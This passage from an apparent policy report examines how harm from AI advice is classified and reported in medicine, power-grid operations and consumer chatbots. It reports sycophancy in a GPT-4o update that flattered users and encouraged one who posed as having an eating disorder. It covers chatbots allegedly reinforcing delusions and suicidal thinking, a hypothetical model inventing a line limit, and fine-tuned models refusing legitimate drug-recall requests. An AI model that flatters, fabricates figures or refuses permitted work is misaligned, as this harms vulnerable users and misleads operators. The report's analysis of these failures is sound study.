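The main argument for these tools is that they are better than the alternative. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, told Riddle that their advice is much better than nothing, or than what "your second cousin" would say. Adam Rodman, a hospital doctor and a senior author of the NOHARM paper, sees great value in using them before or after an appointment but discourages people from using them to triage emergencies.

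The same incomplete answer has different consequences for a doctor and for a patient. If a model recommends an inhaler but leaves out the warning signs that call for an ambulance, a doctor will probably know them and tell the patient. A patient alone at home may never learn that the warning signs were missing.

### A severity table written in advance

NOHARM and the triage study rate advice after a model has given it. Medical device regulators usually judge how serious a product's failures could be before anyone uses it. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published a table for doing this in 2014. The table assigns software to a category, with IV the highest, based on how serious the patient's condition is and what role the software's output plays in care.

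| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

A condition is critical if accurate and timely diagnosis or treatment is vital to prevent death or long-term disability. Software "drives" management if its output guides the next step, including triage. It "informs" management if it only supplies information that does not call for immediate action. An app that decides whether someone having an asthma attack needs to go to the emergency department would be in category III. A reference tool that lists treatments for a mild rash would be in category I.

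Under the framework, the category also depends on who uses the software. If laypeople use it for a serious condition without professional support, the condition counts as critical. The same output can therefore move up a category when it goes to a patient instead of a doctor.

The table leaves out how often the software fails and how many people use it. This lets regulators apply it before there is any evidence, and it keeps a low error rate from hiding a deadly kind of error. But the category depends on the maker's own statement of what the software is for, so the maker largely determines where its product falls on the scale the regulators wrote.

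### Intended use and the 2026 guidance

US law also defines a medical device by its purpose, as a product its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can infer this intention from a product's labels, advertising and design, so a disclaimer doesn't settle whether a product is a device. The FDA uses its own device classes rather than the IMDRF's categories, although it refers software makers to the table.

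Congress exempted some decision-support software from device regulation in 2016. The FDA (2026) explained how it interprets the exemption in guidance that it revised twice in January 2026. Software must meet four criteria to qualify:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
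- It gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she need not rely mainly on the software.

The third criterion excludes software for patients. According to the FDA, software that gives patients or their carers recommendations about a disease meets the definition of a device. Under other policies, though, the agency chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk products.

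The FDA also considers urgency. It argues that a professional who must act quickly has no time to review the software's reasoning and is more likely to follow it blindly. For example, the agency will not enforce device rules against software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking and blood pressure. If the same software predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours, it is a device under FDA oversight. The agency makes the same distinction between software that suggests care for chronic back pain and software that suggests care for back pain after an injury.

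This is a kind of severity threshold, since urgent conditions tend to be dangerous. It fits the triage study well, because the harmful errors there were errors of timing. It fits NOHARM less well, because those cases were rarely urgent and most of the severe errors were omissions. A doctor who reviews the basis for every recommendation on the screen may find them all sound and still not notice that an important one is missing. The FDA advises makers to point out missing patient data, but this doesn't help doctors notice missing recommendations.

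The guidance was part of a move towards lighter regulation. Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) reports that FDA Commissioner Marty Makary said the revisions would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", and that the agency issued them without asking for public comment. A day after the first revision, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026). The decision-support guidance it reissued on 29 January still lists the withdrawn document among its existing policies.

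### Who must report a failure

Once a product is classified as a medical device, federal rules specify which failures its maker and the hospitals that use it must report, and how quickly. The deadlines run from the day the maker or hospital learns of the event.

| Who reports | Event | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Death or serious injury that the device may have caused or contributed to | FDA | 30 calendar days |
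| Manufacturer | Malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to death or serious injury if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | Reportable event that calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or one for which the FDA has requested fast reports | FDA | 5 working days |
| Hospital | Death that the device may have caused or contributed to | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
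| Hospital | Serious injury that the device may have caused or contributed to | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |

An injury is serious if it threatens life, causes permanent damage, or needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent permanent damage. Nursing homes and outpatient clinics have the same duties as hospitals, but doctors' private offices do not.

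The malfunction rule covers near misses, unlike the AI laws that Gomez and colleagues examined. If the software is a device and the nurse from the first example catches the overdose, the manufacturer may have to report the error even though the patient is unharmed.

However, the manufacturer has to hear about the problem first. Hospitals don't have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody, so the nurse's discovery may never be reported outside the ward. Omissions are even harder to report, because a malfunction is a failure to meet specifications or perform as intended, and few manufacturers promise that their software will mention every test a patient needs.

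### Why a general chatbot can fall outside the rules

An app sold to tell asthma patients whether they need the emergency department is a medical device. A general-purpose chatbot can give identical advice, but it may not be a device if its maker doesn't intend it for medical use. In that case, the IMDRF table doesn't cover it, it needs no FDA review, and its maker has no duty to report a death. Under European law, whether a product is a medical device also depends on the maker's intended purpose.

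ChatGPT Health is a harder case. OpenAI designed it for health questions and put "Health" in its name, which suggests a medical purpose, but the company says it "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". The FDA could treat telling someone to wait 48 hours before seeing a doctor as general information or as a medical recommendation, depending on how broadly it reads its own guidance. Makary has said that some software can provide health information without FDA regulation, according to Gizmodo.

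Girish Nadkarni, the triage study's senior author, told Healthcare Brew that people will use such tools for medical decisions whatever the maker intends, so someone should test where they fail. This is a strong argument for looking at actual use. But if every product that people ask about their health counted as a medical device, search engines and general chatbots would too. Their makers might respond by refusing medical questions, and patients with nowhere else to ask would lose advice that is often useful.

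The FDA is reconsidering how to regulate devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess the devices' risks, review them before sale and monitor them afterwards. It proposed judging the devices by how independently they act and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be, much like the two sides of the IMDRF table. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, healthcare providers and companies sent hundreds of comments.

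The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two-part test but opposes extending it to software outside the legal definition of a device. With that limit, the test would improve the rules for the asthma app but not change them for the general chatbot. If a patient died after following bad advice from the app, its maker would have to report the death to the FDA within 30 days of learning of it, but the chatbot's maker would have no such duty under the device rules if the chatbot had given the same advice.

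## Wrong answers in the power grid control room

A bad decision in a power grid's control room can black out a city, whereas bad medical advice usually harms one patient at a time. Grid operators and laboratories are nevertheless starting to use language models for control-room work. So far the models summarise alarms, search procedures, check planned outages and suggest actions, while people decide which switches to open.

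### What operators do

Electricity supply has to match demand from moment to moment. *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) divides the job into three parts: estimating demand, scheduling power stations to meet it, and choosing the lines that will carry the power. One computer system shows operators live measurements and lets them control equipment remotely. Another calculates what would happen if a line or a power station failed. Operators have to pass an exam set by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the high-voltage grid.

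Much of a grid operator's work is reading. NERC's standards alone fill 1,926 pages, and regional and company rules bring the total to several thousand. Operators also have to deal with alarms, and Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* gives a figure of 1,000 an hour. A language model can find the right page of a procedure or group the alarms that come from the same fault. But if it summarized the alarms and left out one in 1,000, an operator who read only the summary would miss one an hour.

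### Outage reviews in California

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs most of California's grid and oversees reliability across much of the western United States. The owner of a power line or power station has to ask before taking it out of service for maintenance, and some CAISO staff review these outage requests. Khuhro (2026), in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, reports that more than 700 requests arrive each day and that reviewing them takes about 40 hours of staff time.

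CAISO now uses Genie, a set of AI agents made by the software company Open Access Technology International (OATI). An agent is a program that can carry out several steps towards a goal on its own. One agent answers questions about operating procedures and cites its sources. Another writes a nightly report that flags unusual requests, and a third monitors critical outages and sends alerts.

In July 2025 Genie was still a pilot, and CAISO's staff were testing four agents one at a time, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. By mid-2026 Genie was in daily use, though reviewers still made the decisions. Khuhro writes that it analyses more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes, before the reviewers start work.

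Khuhro, a senior vice-president at OATI, reports how much time Genie saves but not how often it is wrong. The most worrying error would be an omission, such as Genie failing to flag that two lines to the same town will be out of service on the same day. A reviewer who once read every request might now concentrate on the ones Genie flagged.

Khuhro describes a conference panel at which someone asked how to test for such misses. The panel recommended comparing the AI's results with those of older methods, and keeping people involved as a second line of defence. The comparison does test for misses, but the second line of defence works only if people still examine requests that Genie did not flag. The staff who run the grid the next day also have a chance to catch a mistake in the nightly report.

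### A prototype for live decisions

eGridGPT is meant to help with decisions that operators make in real time. It is a prototype from a US national laboratory, the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, now called the National Laboratory of the Rockies. Choi and colleagues describe an eleven-step process, which comes down to this:

1. The operator asks a question, and the software adds live data from the grid.
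2. The language model drafts suggestions, which the operator cannot see yet.
3. The software tests them on a digital twin, a simulation of the grid based on the laws of physics.
4. The operator can add complications, such as a failed communications link, and the software runs the simulation again.
5. The software removes any suggestion that could cause a serious disruption, and the operator chooses from the rest.

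eGridGPT cannot carry out a suggestion itself. Choi and colleagues give this as one reason for leaving the final decision to a person. The other is that the software is not legally accountable.

The process is sensible, but the paper's only experiment didn't measure how many dangerous suggestions the simulation would stop. The researchers had a language model match the names of equipment in two databases, a useful task that took minutes instead of weeks.

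The laboratory has since built an alarm tool on top of eGridGPT. Kroposki's slides show it grouping alarms and proposing responses with a yes-or-no prompt. If the grid's frequency is falling, for example, it proposes changing the output of power stations. The project was still at the research stage in June 2026, when Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, listed the obstacles to its adoption, including a lack of training data and the risk of extreme events unlike anything in that data.

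### From an invented limit to a blackout

Suppose a town uses 400 megawatts (MW) and gets its power through three lines, each of which can safely carry 250 MW. One line is out for maintenance, so the other two carry 200 MW each. A repair crew asks to work on the second line. The operator asks a language model whether the third line could supply the town alone, and the model gives a made-up limit of 450 MW for that line.

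If the operator believes this and opens the switch, the third line has to carry 400 MW, 60% more than its real limit. Protective equipment disconnects the line to prevent damage, and the town loses power.

Three checks could prevent this. The operator could look up the limit in the original document. A simulation would show 400 MW on a line rated for 250. A colleague might remember the real figure or ask where the new one came from. Choi and colleagues write that operators reach decisions by consensus and must document how they did so. But the eGridGPT process ends with a single operator, so a utility that wanted a second person to approve each action would have to add that step.

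Some software also checks the order of switching. *AI Has to be Reliable Before We Trust it with our Grid* (Knuckey, 2026) describes a demonstration in which an operator told an AI system to open a disconnector, a switch that isolates equipment. The system had derived a rule from the utility's written procedures and would not open the disconnector until someone had opened the circuit breaker. This check would not save the town, though, because the operator there opens the switches in the right order and is wrong only about the limit.

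In the hypothetical control room at the start of this report, the model made ten errors a month, 2% of them went uncaught, and each uncaught error cost $10 million. The three checks could produce that 2% if the operator missed half of the errors, the simulation missed a fifth of those, and the colleague missed a fifth of what was left. The table shows what happens when some of the checks fail.

| Invented figures | Operator misses | Simulation misses | Colleague misses | Nobody catches | Expected harm per month |
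|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three checks work | 50% | 20% | 20% | 2% | $2 million |
| The simulation uses the model's limit | 50% | 100% | 20% | 10% | $10 million |
| The colleague also trusts the model's limit | 50% | 100% | 100% | 50% | $50 million |
| The model acts alone after a sound simulation | 100% | 20% | 100% | 20% | $20 million |

If someone enters the invented 450 MW limit into the simulation, the plan will pass. Nabla's fact-checking of medical notes had the same weakness. The simulation should therefore take its limits from the utility's records, never from the model's answer.

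These checks reduce the chance of a blackout but not its size, which other barriers limit. If the operator notices the overload in time, they can cut off 150 MW of demand and keep the other 250 MW supplied. The protective equipment causes the blackout, but it also limits the harm, because engineers can restore an undamaged line much sooner than they can rebuild a damaged one.

### Letting the model act

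Kroposki's list of functions for future control rooms includes "automation especially in emergency condition". The argument for this is speed, since nobody can read and weigh an alarm every 3.6 seconds. But a model is also most likely to encounter conditions missing from its training data during an emergency, when people have the least time to correct it. For similar reasons, the FDA regulates medical software more strictly when it is used for urgent decisions.

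A post on Energy Central, a power industry website, argues that an AI agent should never control a system that operates or monitors the high-voltage grid. Its reasons are that nobody can definitively audit a language model and that a seemingly fixed fault may return in a slightly different form. Grids already rely on automatic equipment that acts faster than any person, such as the protection on the town's third line. But that equipment follows fixed rules, which engineers can test in advance.

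Knuckey's interviewees in the technology industry would require AI for the grid to give the same answer every time, draw on structured knowledge, indicate when it lacks the information to answer, and show its sources. Consistent answers make a system easier to test but not necessarily right, since a model could give the same wrong figure of 450 MW every time. Showing sources would help more in this case, because the operator could see that the figure had none.

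Knuckey also points out that the tool saves little time if a person has to verify every answer. This is a serious problem only for some tasks. Checking one limit in a cited document takes a minute, but checking that Genie has missed nothing in 500 outage requests could take almost as long as the original review.

Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, would base the amount of automation on the consequences of failure. A utility could safely automate much of the work on energy reports for its customers, but it might need a conventional backup and a manual override for systems that disconnect equipment automatically.

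### What the security agencies recommend

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, a guide for operators of critical infrastructure. The guidance covers power grids, waterworks and other systems in which computers control physical equipment. It states that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems.

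The guidance allows other uses. It notes that language models typically run on business networks, sometimes with data exported from the control systems, while simpler predictive models work closer to the equipment. It recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Utilities should also decide in advance how badly an AI system has to perform before they return to conventional methods.

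This last recommendation lets the deployer set a severity threshold. The agencies give no figure, and the guidance is not binding. Its ban on safety decisions is also open to interpretation. "Safety" here means physical safety, so a utility could argue that planning next week's maintenance is not a safety decision, even if a mistake in the plan later caused a blackout.

CISA also tells utilities what to demand from AI vendors. A vendor should warn its customers if it finds signs that its product can give improper advice, and the utility should be able to switch AI features off. Large utilities may be able to get these terms into a contract, but Stewart and colleagues observe that smaller ones often lack the bargaining power, and that there is no widespread regulation of AI in the electricity sector to make up for it.

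The original developer may not be a party to these contracts. For security reasons, eGridGPT uses only models that a utility can download and run on its own computers, such as Meta's Llama 3. The utility would therefore have to find the fault and act on it itself.

### How many megawatts, for how long

The sector does have binding thresholds, but they apply to disturbances on the grid, whatever software the utility uses. US utilities report these on form DOE-417, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Electric Emergency Incident and Disturbance Report*. The version approved until 31 May 2027 has 27 criteria, including these:

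| Event | Threshold | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled loss of firm load | 300 MW for 15 minutes, from a single incident | 1 hour |
| Deliberate cut in firm load under an emergency policy | 100 MW | 1 hour |
| Customers without power | More than 50,000 for 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Uncontrolled loss of firm load at a smaller company (peak demand up to 3,000 MW) | 200 MW for 15 minutes, from a single incident | 24 hours or the end of the next business day, whichever is later |
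| Control centre unable to monitor or control the grid | 30 minutes | 24 hours or the end of the next business day, whichever is later |

Firm load is demand that the utility has committed to supply without interruption. When an event meets several criteria, the shortest deadline applies.

NERC has its own reporting standard, EOP-004. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE417 Form Instructions*, a DOE-417 report also satisfies EOP-004 for every event in the table except the loss of 50,000 customers, provided that the Department shares the report with NERC. The utility has to tick a box to allow this.

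### A wrong suggestion that costs 400 MW

Suppose the operator opens the second line at 2 p.m., the third line disconnects at once, and the town has no power until 4 p.m. The loss meets the 300 MW threshold at 2:15, after lasting 15 minutes. The utility must send its first report by 3 p.m., while the town is still without power, and a final report within 72 hours. If the operators are too busy to fill in the form, they can telephone first.

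If the average customer was using 2 kilowatts, 200,000 customers lost power, so the outage also meets the 50,000-customer criterion. If all 400 MW went to one aluminium smelter, only one customer lost power, but the outage would still meet the megawatt threshold. Neither threshold depends on whether engineers fully restored the supply, as they did here, but this could matter under the European Union's test, which depends on whether a disruption was irreversible.

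Small changes to the scenario can change whether the utility must report it. The table is for a large utility and covers only the thresholds for lost load and lost customers.

| What happens after the model invents the limit | First report due |
|---|---|
| The town loses 400 MW for two hours | 1 hour |
| The town loses 400 MW for ten minutes | None |
| Another town, with 40,000 customers, loses 250 MW for two hours | None |
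| The operator cuts off 150 MW to save the third line | 1 hour |
| A colleague notices the wrong limit | None |

The operator who limits the damage by deliberately cutting 150 MW has to report it within an hour, but an uncontrolled loss of 250 MW may need no report. The Department has good reason to want to hear about deliberate cuts early, because they are a sign that the grid was in trouble.

The thresholds for lost load and customers without power apply whatever the cause, so the utility would have the same duty to report if a storm had brought down the line. Some other criteria depend on the cause, including those for physical attacks, cyber incidents and fuel shortages. If an attacker had manipulated the model into giving the wrong limit, the utility might have to report a cyber incident even if few customers had lost power.

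The grid reporting rules ignore the cause of an incident, which gives them a clear advantage over the rules for medical devices, where the duty to report depends on what the product is for. A utility has to report the loss of 400 MW whether the advice that led to it came from a specialised grid tool, a general chatbot or a colleague. It also doesn't need to work out what went wrong before the first reporting deadline.

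But the reports reveal little about AI. The form's list of causes has no entry for it, and the utility would probably tick "operator action(s)", since the operator opened the switch. The utility could mention the model in the written description, but parts of that may stay confidential. Only utilities and other grid companies have to report, so the model's developer may never hear about the blackout.

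Adding an entry for AI under "cause" would be a small change. The Department's latest revision already added subcategories for some causes, according to the American Public Power Association. It also added a criterion for sudden losses of power from inverter-based resources, which include solar farms and batteries. The AI entry would be harder to fill in correctly, because an operator may not know whether a figure in a summary came from a document or from the model. Utilities could correct the entry in the final report, after examining their records.

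### What the lack of known cases means

Knuckey and Khuhro both discuss the danger of wrong advice, but neither describes a blackout caused by a language model. This is somewhat reassuring about current uses, in which people review the output and often have hours to do so. It is weak evidence about live switching advice, which is still largely experimental. An outage that began with a model's mistake could also be recorded as operator error, and public databases of AI incidents have gaps.

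Even with complete records, it would take a long time to prove that such advice is safe. If a model advises on 1,000 decisions and none causes a blackout, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000, at 95% confidence. The hypothetical control room uses its model 1,000 times a month, so one month without a blackout would be consistent with a long-run average of three a month. To show that the rate was below one in 100,000, the control room would need about 300,000 uses without a blackout, which would take 25 years.

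Mistakes that someone catches provide evidence much sooner. The same control room would record about ten a month, enough to show within a year whether a new version of the model was much worse than the old one. CISA already advises utilities to log what their AI systems receive and produce, but a utility that catches an invented limit in time doesn't have to report it on form DOE-417.

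## Excessive agreement in consumer chatbots

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is false or bad for them. A sycophantic chatbot might praise a poor business plan, take the user's side in every quarrel or agree with an unfounded belief that the neighbours are spies. Users are unlikely to catch these errors because people seldom question an answer that agrees with them.

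Chatbots' tendency to agree too much comes partly from training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company has a model write responses, scores them using several "reward signals", and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. If users' approval counts for too much, the model learns to please them.

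### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

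The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, reports that when one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement, ChatGPT gave it.

Before OpenAI launched the update, automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch concentrated on malicious users, and no pre-launch test tracked sycophancy. The only warning came from expert testers who had spent time talking to the model, some of whom said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update despite these concerns because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

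The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then used their approval to check the result, so a model that had become too agreeable would have passed easily.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could move this fast because it was both developer and deployer, so it saw how people reacted and could withdraw the update without anyone's permission.

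OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. This is a kind of severity threshold, but OpenAI did not specify how sycophantic a model would have to be before it blocked the launch. The company would write the standard, rate the model and decide whether to launch it, and nobody outside the company could hold it to the promise.

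### How many users are in crisis

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which concedes that a single default personality could not suit them all. Flattery is an annoyance for most of them, but an agreeable answer can be fatal for someone who is planning suicide or losing touch with reality.

The table shows OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of the share of users who showed such signs in a given week, from *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users that month, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*, and more than 900 million by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The last column assumes the shares stayed the same.

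| Sign in a given week | Share of users | Of 800 million | Of 900 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 | 1,350,000 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,200,000 | 1,350,000 |

These figures don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since any group of 800 million people includes many in crisis. The rows also overlap, because one person can show several signs. OpenAI warns that because such conversations are so rare, small changes in how it measures them could change the estimates considerably.

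The shares help explain why an A/B test can miss a severe harm. In a hypothetical test of a new version on 100,000 people, about 70 would show signs of psychosis or mania and about 150 would show signs of suicidal planning. Even if the new version made all of them worse, they would be at most 0.22% of the group, too few to move an average rating. Some of them might also give the harmful answers a thumbs-up.

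OpenAI published the estimates along with an update to GPT-5, the model that had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default. In test conversations about psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, the share of responses that met the company's standard rose from 27% to 92%. In those about suicide and self-harm, it rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI chose these conversations to be hard, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate for the 1.2 million users.

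OpenAI wrote the standard, with advice from clinicians. When clinicians rated responses as desirable or undesirable, they agreed 71 to 77% of the time. Two people rating by coin toss would agree half the time, so the clinicians agreed much more than chance would predict, but they still often disagreed about whether a particular answer was acceptable.

Outside tests also suggest that newer models are better. In August 2026 the research group Transluce published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between AI models and users in crisis. According to its automated judges, GPT-4o and other older models reinforced delusions or mania in 69 to 82% of conversations, compared with about 2 to 36% for the newest models. Nobody was hurt in these simulations, but *AI Chatbots Found to Reinforce Delusions and Encourage Harmful Behavior* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor,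 describes a similar study as showing direct harm.

Transluce could test the older models only through the developer interface, and those models may have behaved differently in the apps. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found large differences between models' behavior in the developer interface and the chat app. In the app, it found less sycophancy and less reinforcement of delusions in ChatGPT-5 than in ChatGPT-4o, but the updated models still behaved badly at substantial rates.

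### Raine v. OpenAI

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists the claims as wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Adam had confided in ChatGPT for months. He died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the sycophantic update, so the update played no part in his death and withdrawing it could not have fixed the faults his parents allege.

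The Raines allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software repeatedly flagged his messages and that the company did nothing. According to Bloomberg Government, they argue in the complaint that OpenAI blocks users who ask for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm in the same way.

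OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Claims Journal (2025), the company responded that the chatbot had told Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had shown serious risk factors for several years before he used it. *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (OpenAI, 2025) adds that the complaint quoted selectively from chats that need more context. OpenAI also argued that Adam had broken its terms of use. Bloomberg's Rachel Metz reported that the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

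Either side could cite the 100 referrals as evidence that ChatGPT did not simply encourage him, or as a sign that it repeatedly detected danger and let the conversations continue. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a post, *Helping people when they need it most*, that ChatGPT sometimes failed to block content because its classifier, the software that sorts messages by risk, "underestimates the severity of what it's seeing". The company said it was adjusting the thresholds and making the safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

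In February 2026 a California court brought twelve cases against OpenAI into a single proceeding, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) includes the Raines' case. The proceeding has moved slowly. Judge Ethan Schulman did not approve the plaintiffs' lead lawyers until August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

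National Law Review points out that the cases apply traditional theories of product liability to a new technology. Strict product liability can make a company pay for a defect even if it was not careless, but it traditionally applies only to products, so the court may have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Causation may be harder still to prove, because even a complete transcript can't show what Adam would have done without the chatbot.

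### Other deaths and the states' lawsuits

The harm can also reach people who never used the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother and then himself. A lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). In April 2026 a federal judge let the case proceed alongside the related cases in state court (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

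More suits followed in October 2026. Tech Justice Law filed one over the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026). On 14 October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had in June. The eight states mainly accuse the company of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They also cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to make them depend on ChatGPT and spend more time on it.

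This approach may avoid some of the difficulty in the Raines' case. To show that a company misled the public about safety, a state would not normally have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death. But OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update only partly supports the charge of manipulation. OpenAI confirmed that it trained on users' approval and launched the update because users liked it, but it also described the sycophancy as unintended and withdrew the update within days.

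### California's companion chatbot law

California passed the first US law on companion chatbots, SB 243, in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies must have a protocol for identifying and responding to users who mention suicidal thoughts or self-harm, according to the California Governor's Office (2025). The chatbot must also remind children every three hours that they are talking to an AI, as TechInformed's *California passes SB 243* reports. Users harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, plus lawyers' fees, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026*.

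Lisson, Feinstein and Floyd write in *SB 243* that the law covers chatbots that give humanlike responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The law exempts several kinds of bot that companies use only for particular tasks. Its definition depends on what a chatbot can do, whereas medical device law depends largely on what a device's maker intends. ChatGPT could therefore count as a companion even though OpenAI offers it as a general assistant.

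SB 243 also has a much lower threshold than California's SB 53, under which reporting starts at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt. Under SB 243, one user's message about suicide is enough to require a response. But the required protocols cover only suicide and self-harm, so a chatbot that agreed with Soelberg's belief about his mother would not necessarily trigger them.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, on the day he signed SB 243. The bill would have banned companion chatbots for children unless they were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviour (DLA Piper, 2025). Newsom objected that this might amount to a ban on children's use of conversational bots, and he promised to work with legislators on additions to SB 243 in 2026. His objection has some force, because the bill's test was whether a chatbot could do harm rather than how often it would,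 and even the best models in Transluce's tests reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% of conversations.

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, which notify parents if a teenager may be in distress. In February 2026 it announced a similar feature that lets adults choose a trusted contact. But *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report in October that the alerts for parents had failed. The same month, Common Sense Media, a child safety group, called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

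### Illogical requests about drugs

Models can be just as agreeable about medicines. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, asked five models to write a letter warning that a brand-name drug had new side effects and that people should take the generic version instead. The request made no sense because both names referred to the same drug, as Tylenol and acetaminophen do. Earlier tests had shown that the models could match brand names to generic names almost perfectly.

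GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote the letter for all 50 drugs. Llama 3 70B refused most often, but only 21 times out of 50. When the researchers told the models that they could refuse and reminded them to recall the drug names first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 47 of the 50 requests and gave the right reason. These versions date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models.

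Chen and colleagues also trained two smaller models on 300 examples of good refusals. After the training, GPT-4o-mini refused all 100 illogical requests about cancer drugs, up from 12. But it turned down five of 20 reasonable requests, and the other model turned down eight. The researchers considered this a successful balance, but a hospital might not, because half of the reasonable requests concerned real drug recalls, and a refusal could delay a warning to patients.

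The study measured how often the models complied, not how much harm the letters would do. A patient who switched from Tylenol to generic acetaminophen would be taking the same medicine, but one who thought they were different drugs and took both could get a double dose, which can damage the liver. In a hospital, a pharmacist would probably notice the mistake, since anyone can look up whether two names refer to one drug. A lonely user who asks a chatbot whether life is worth living has no reference book to check its answer against, and often nobody else sees that answer.

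People also ask consumer chatbots clinical questions, with no pharmacist to check the answers. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. If the allegation is true, a general chatbot planned a change in treatment without the checks a doctor would make.

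### Vulnerable users of an ordinary product

Raman and colleagues recommend setting separate limits for each field of use. This works well for the house plant and hospital examples, but a rule based only on sector would set lenient limits for a consumer chatbot, even though people in crisis use it.

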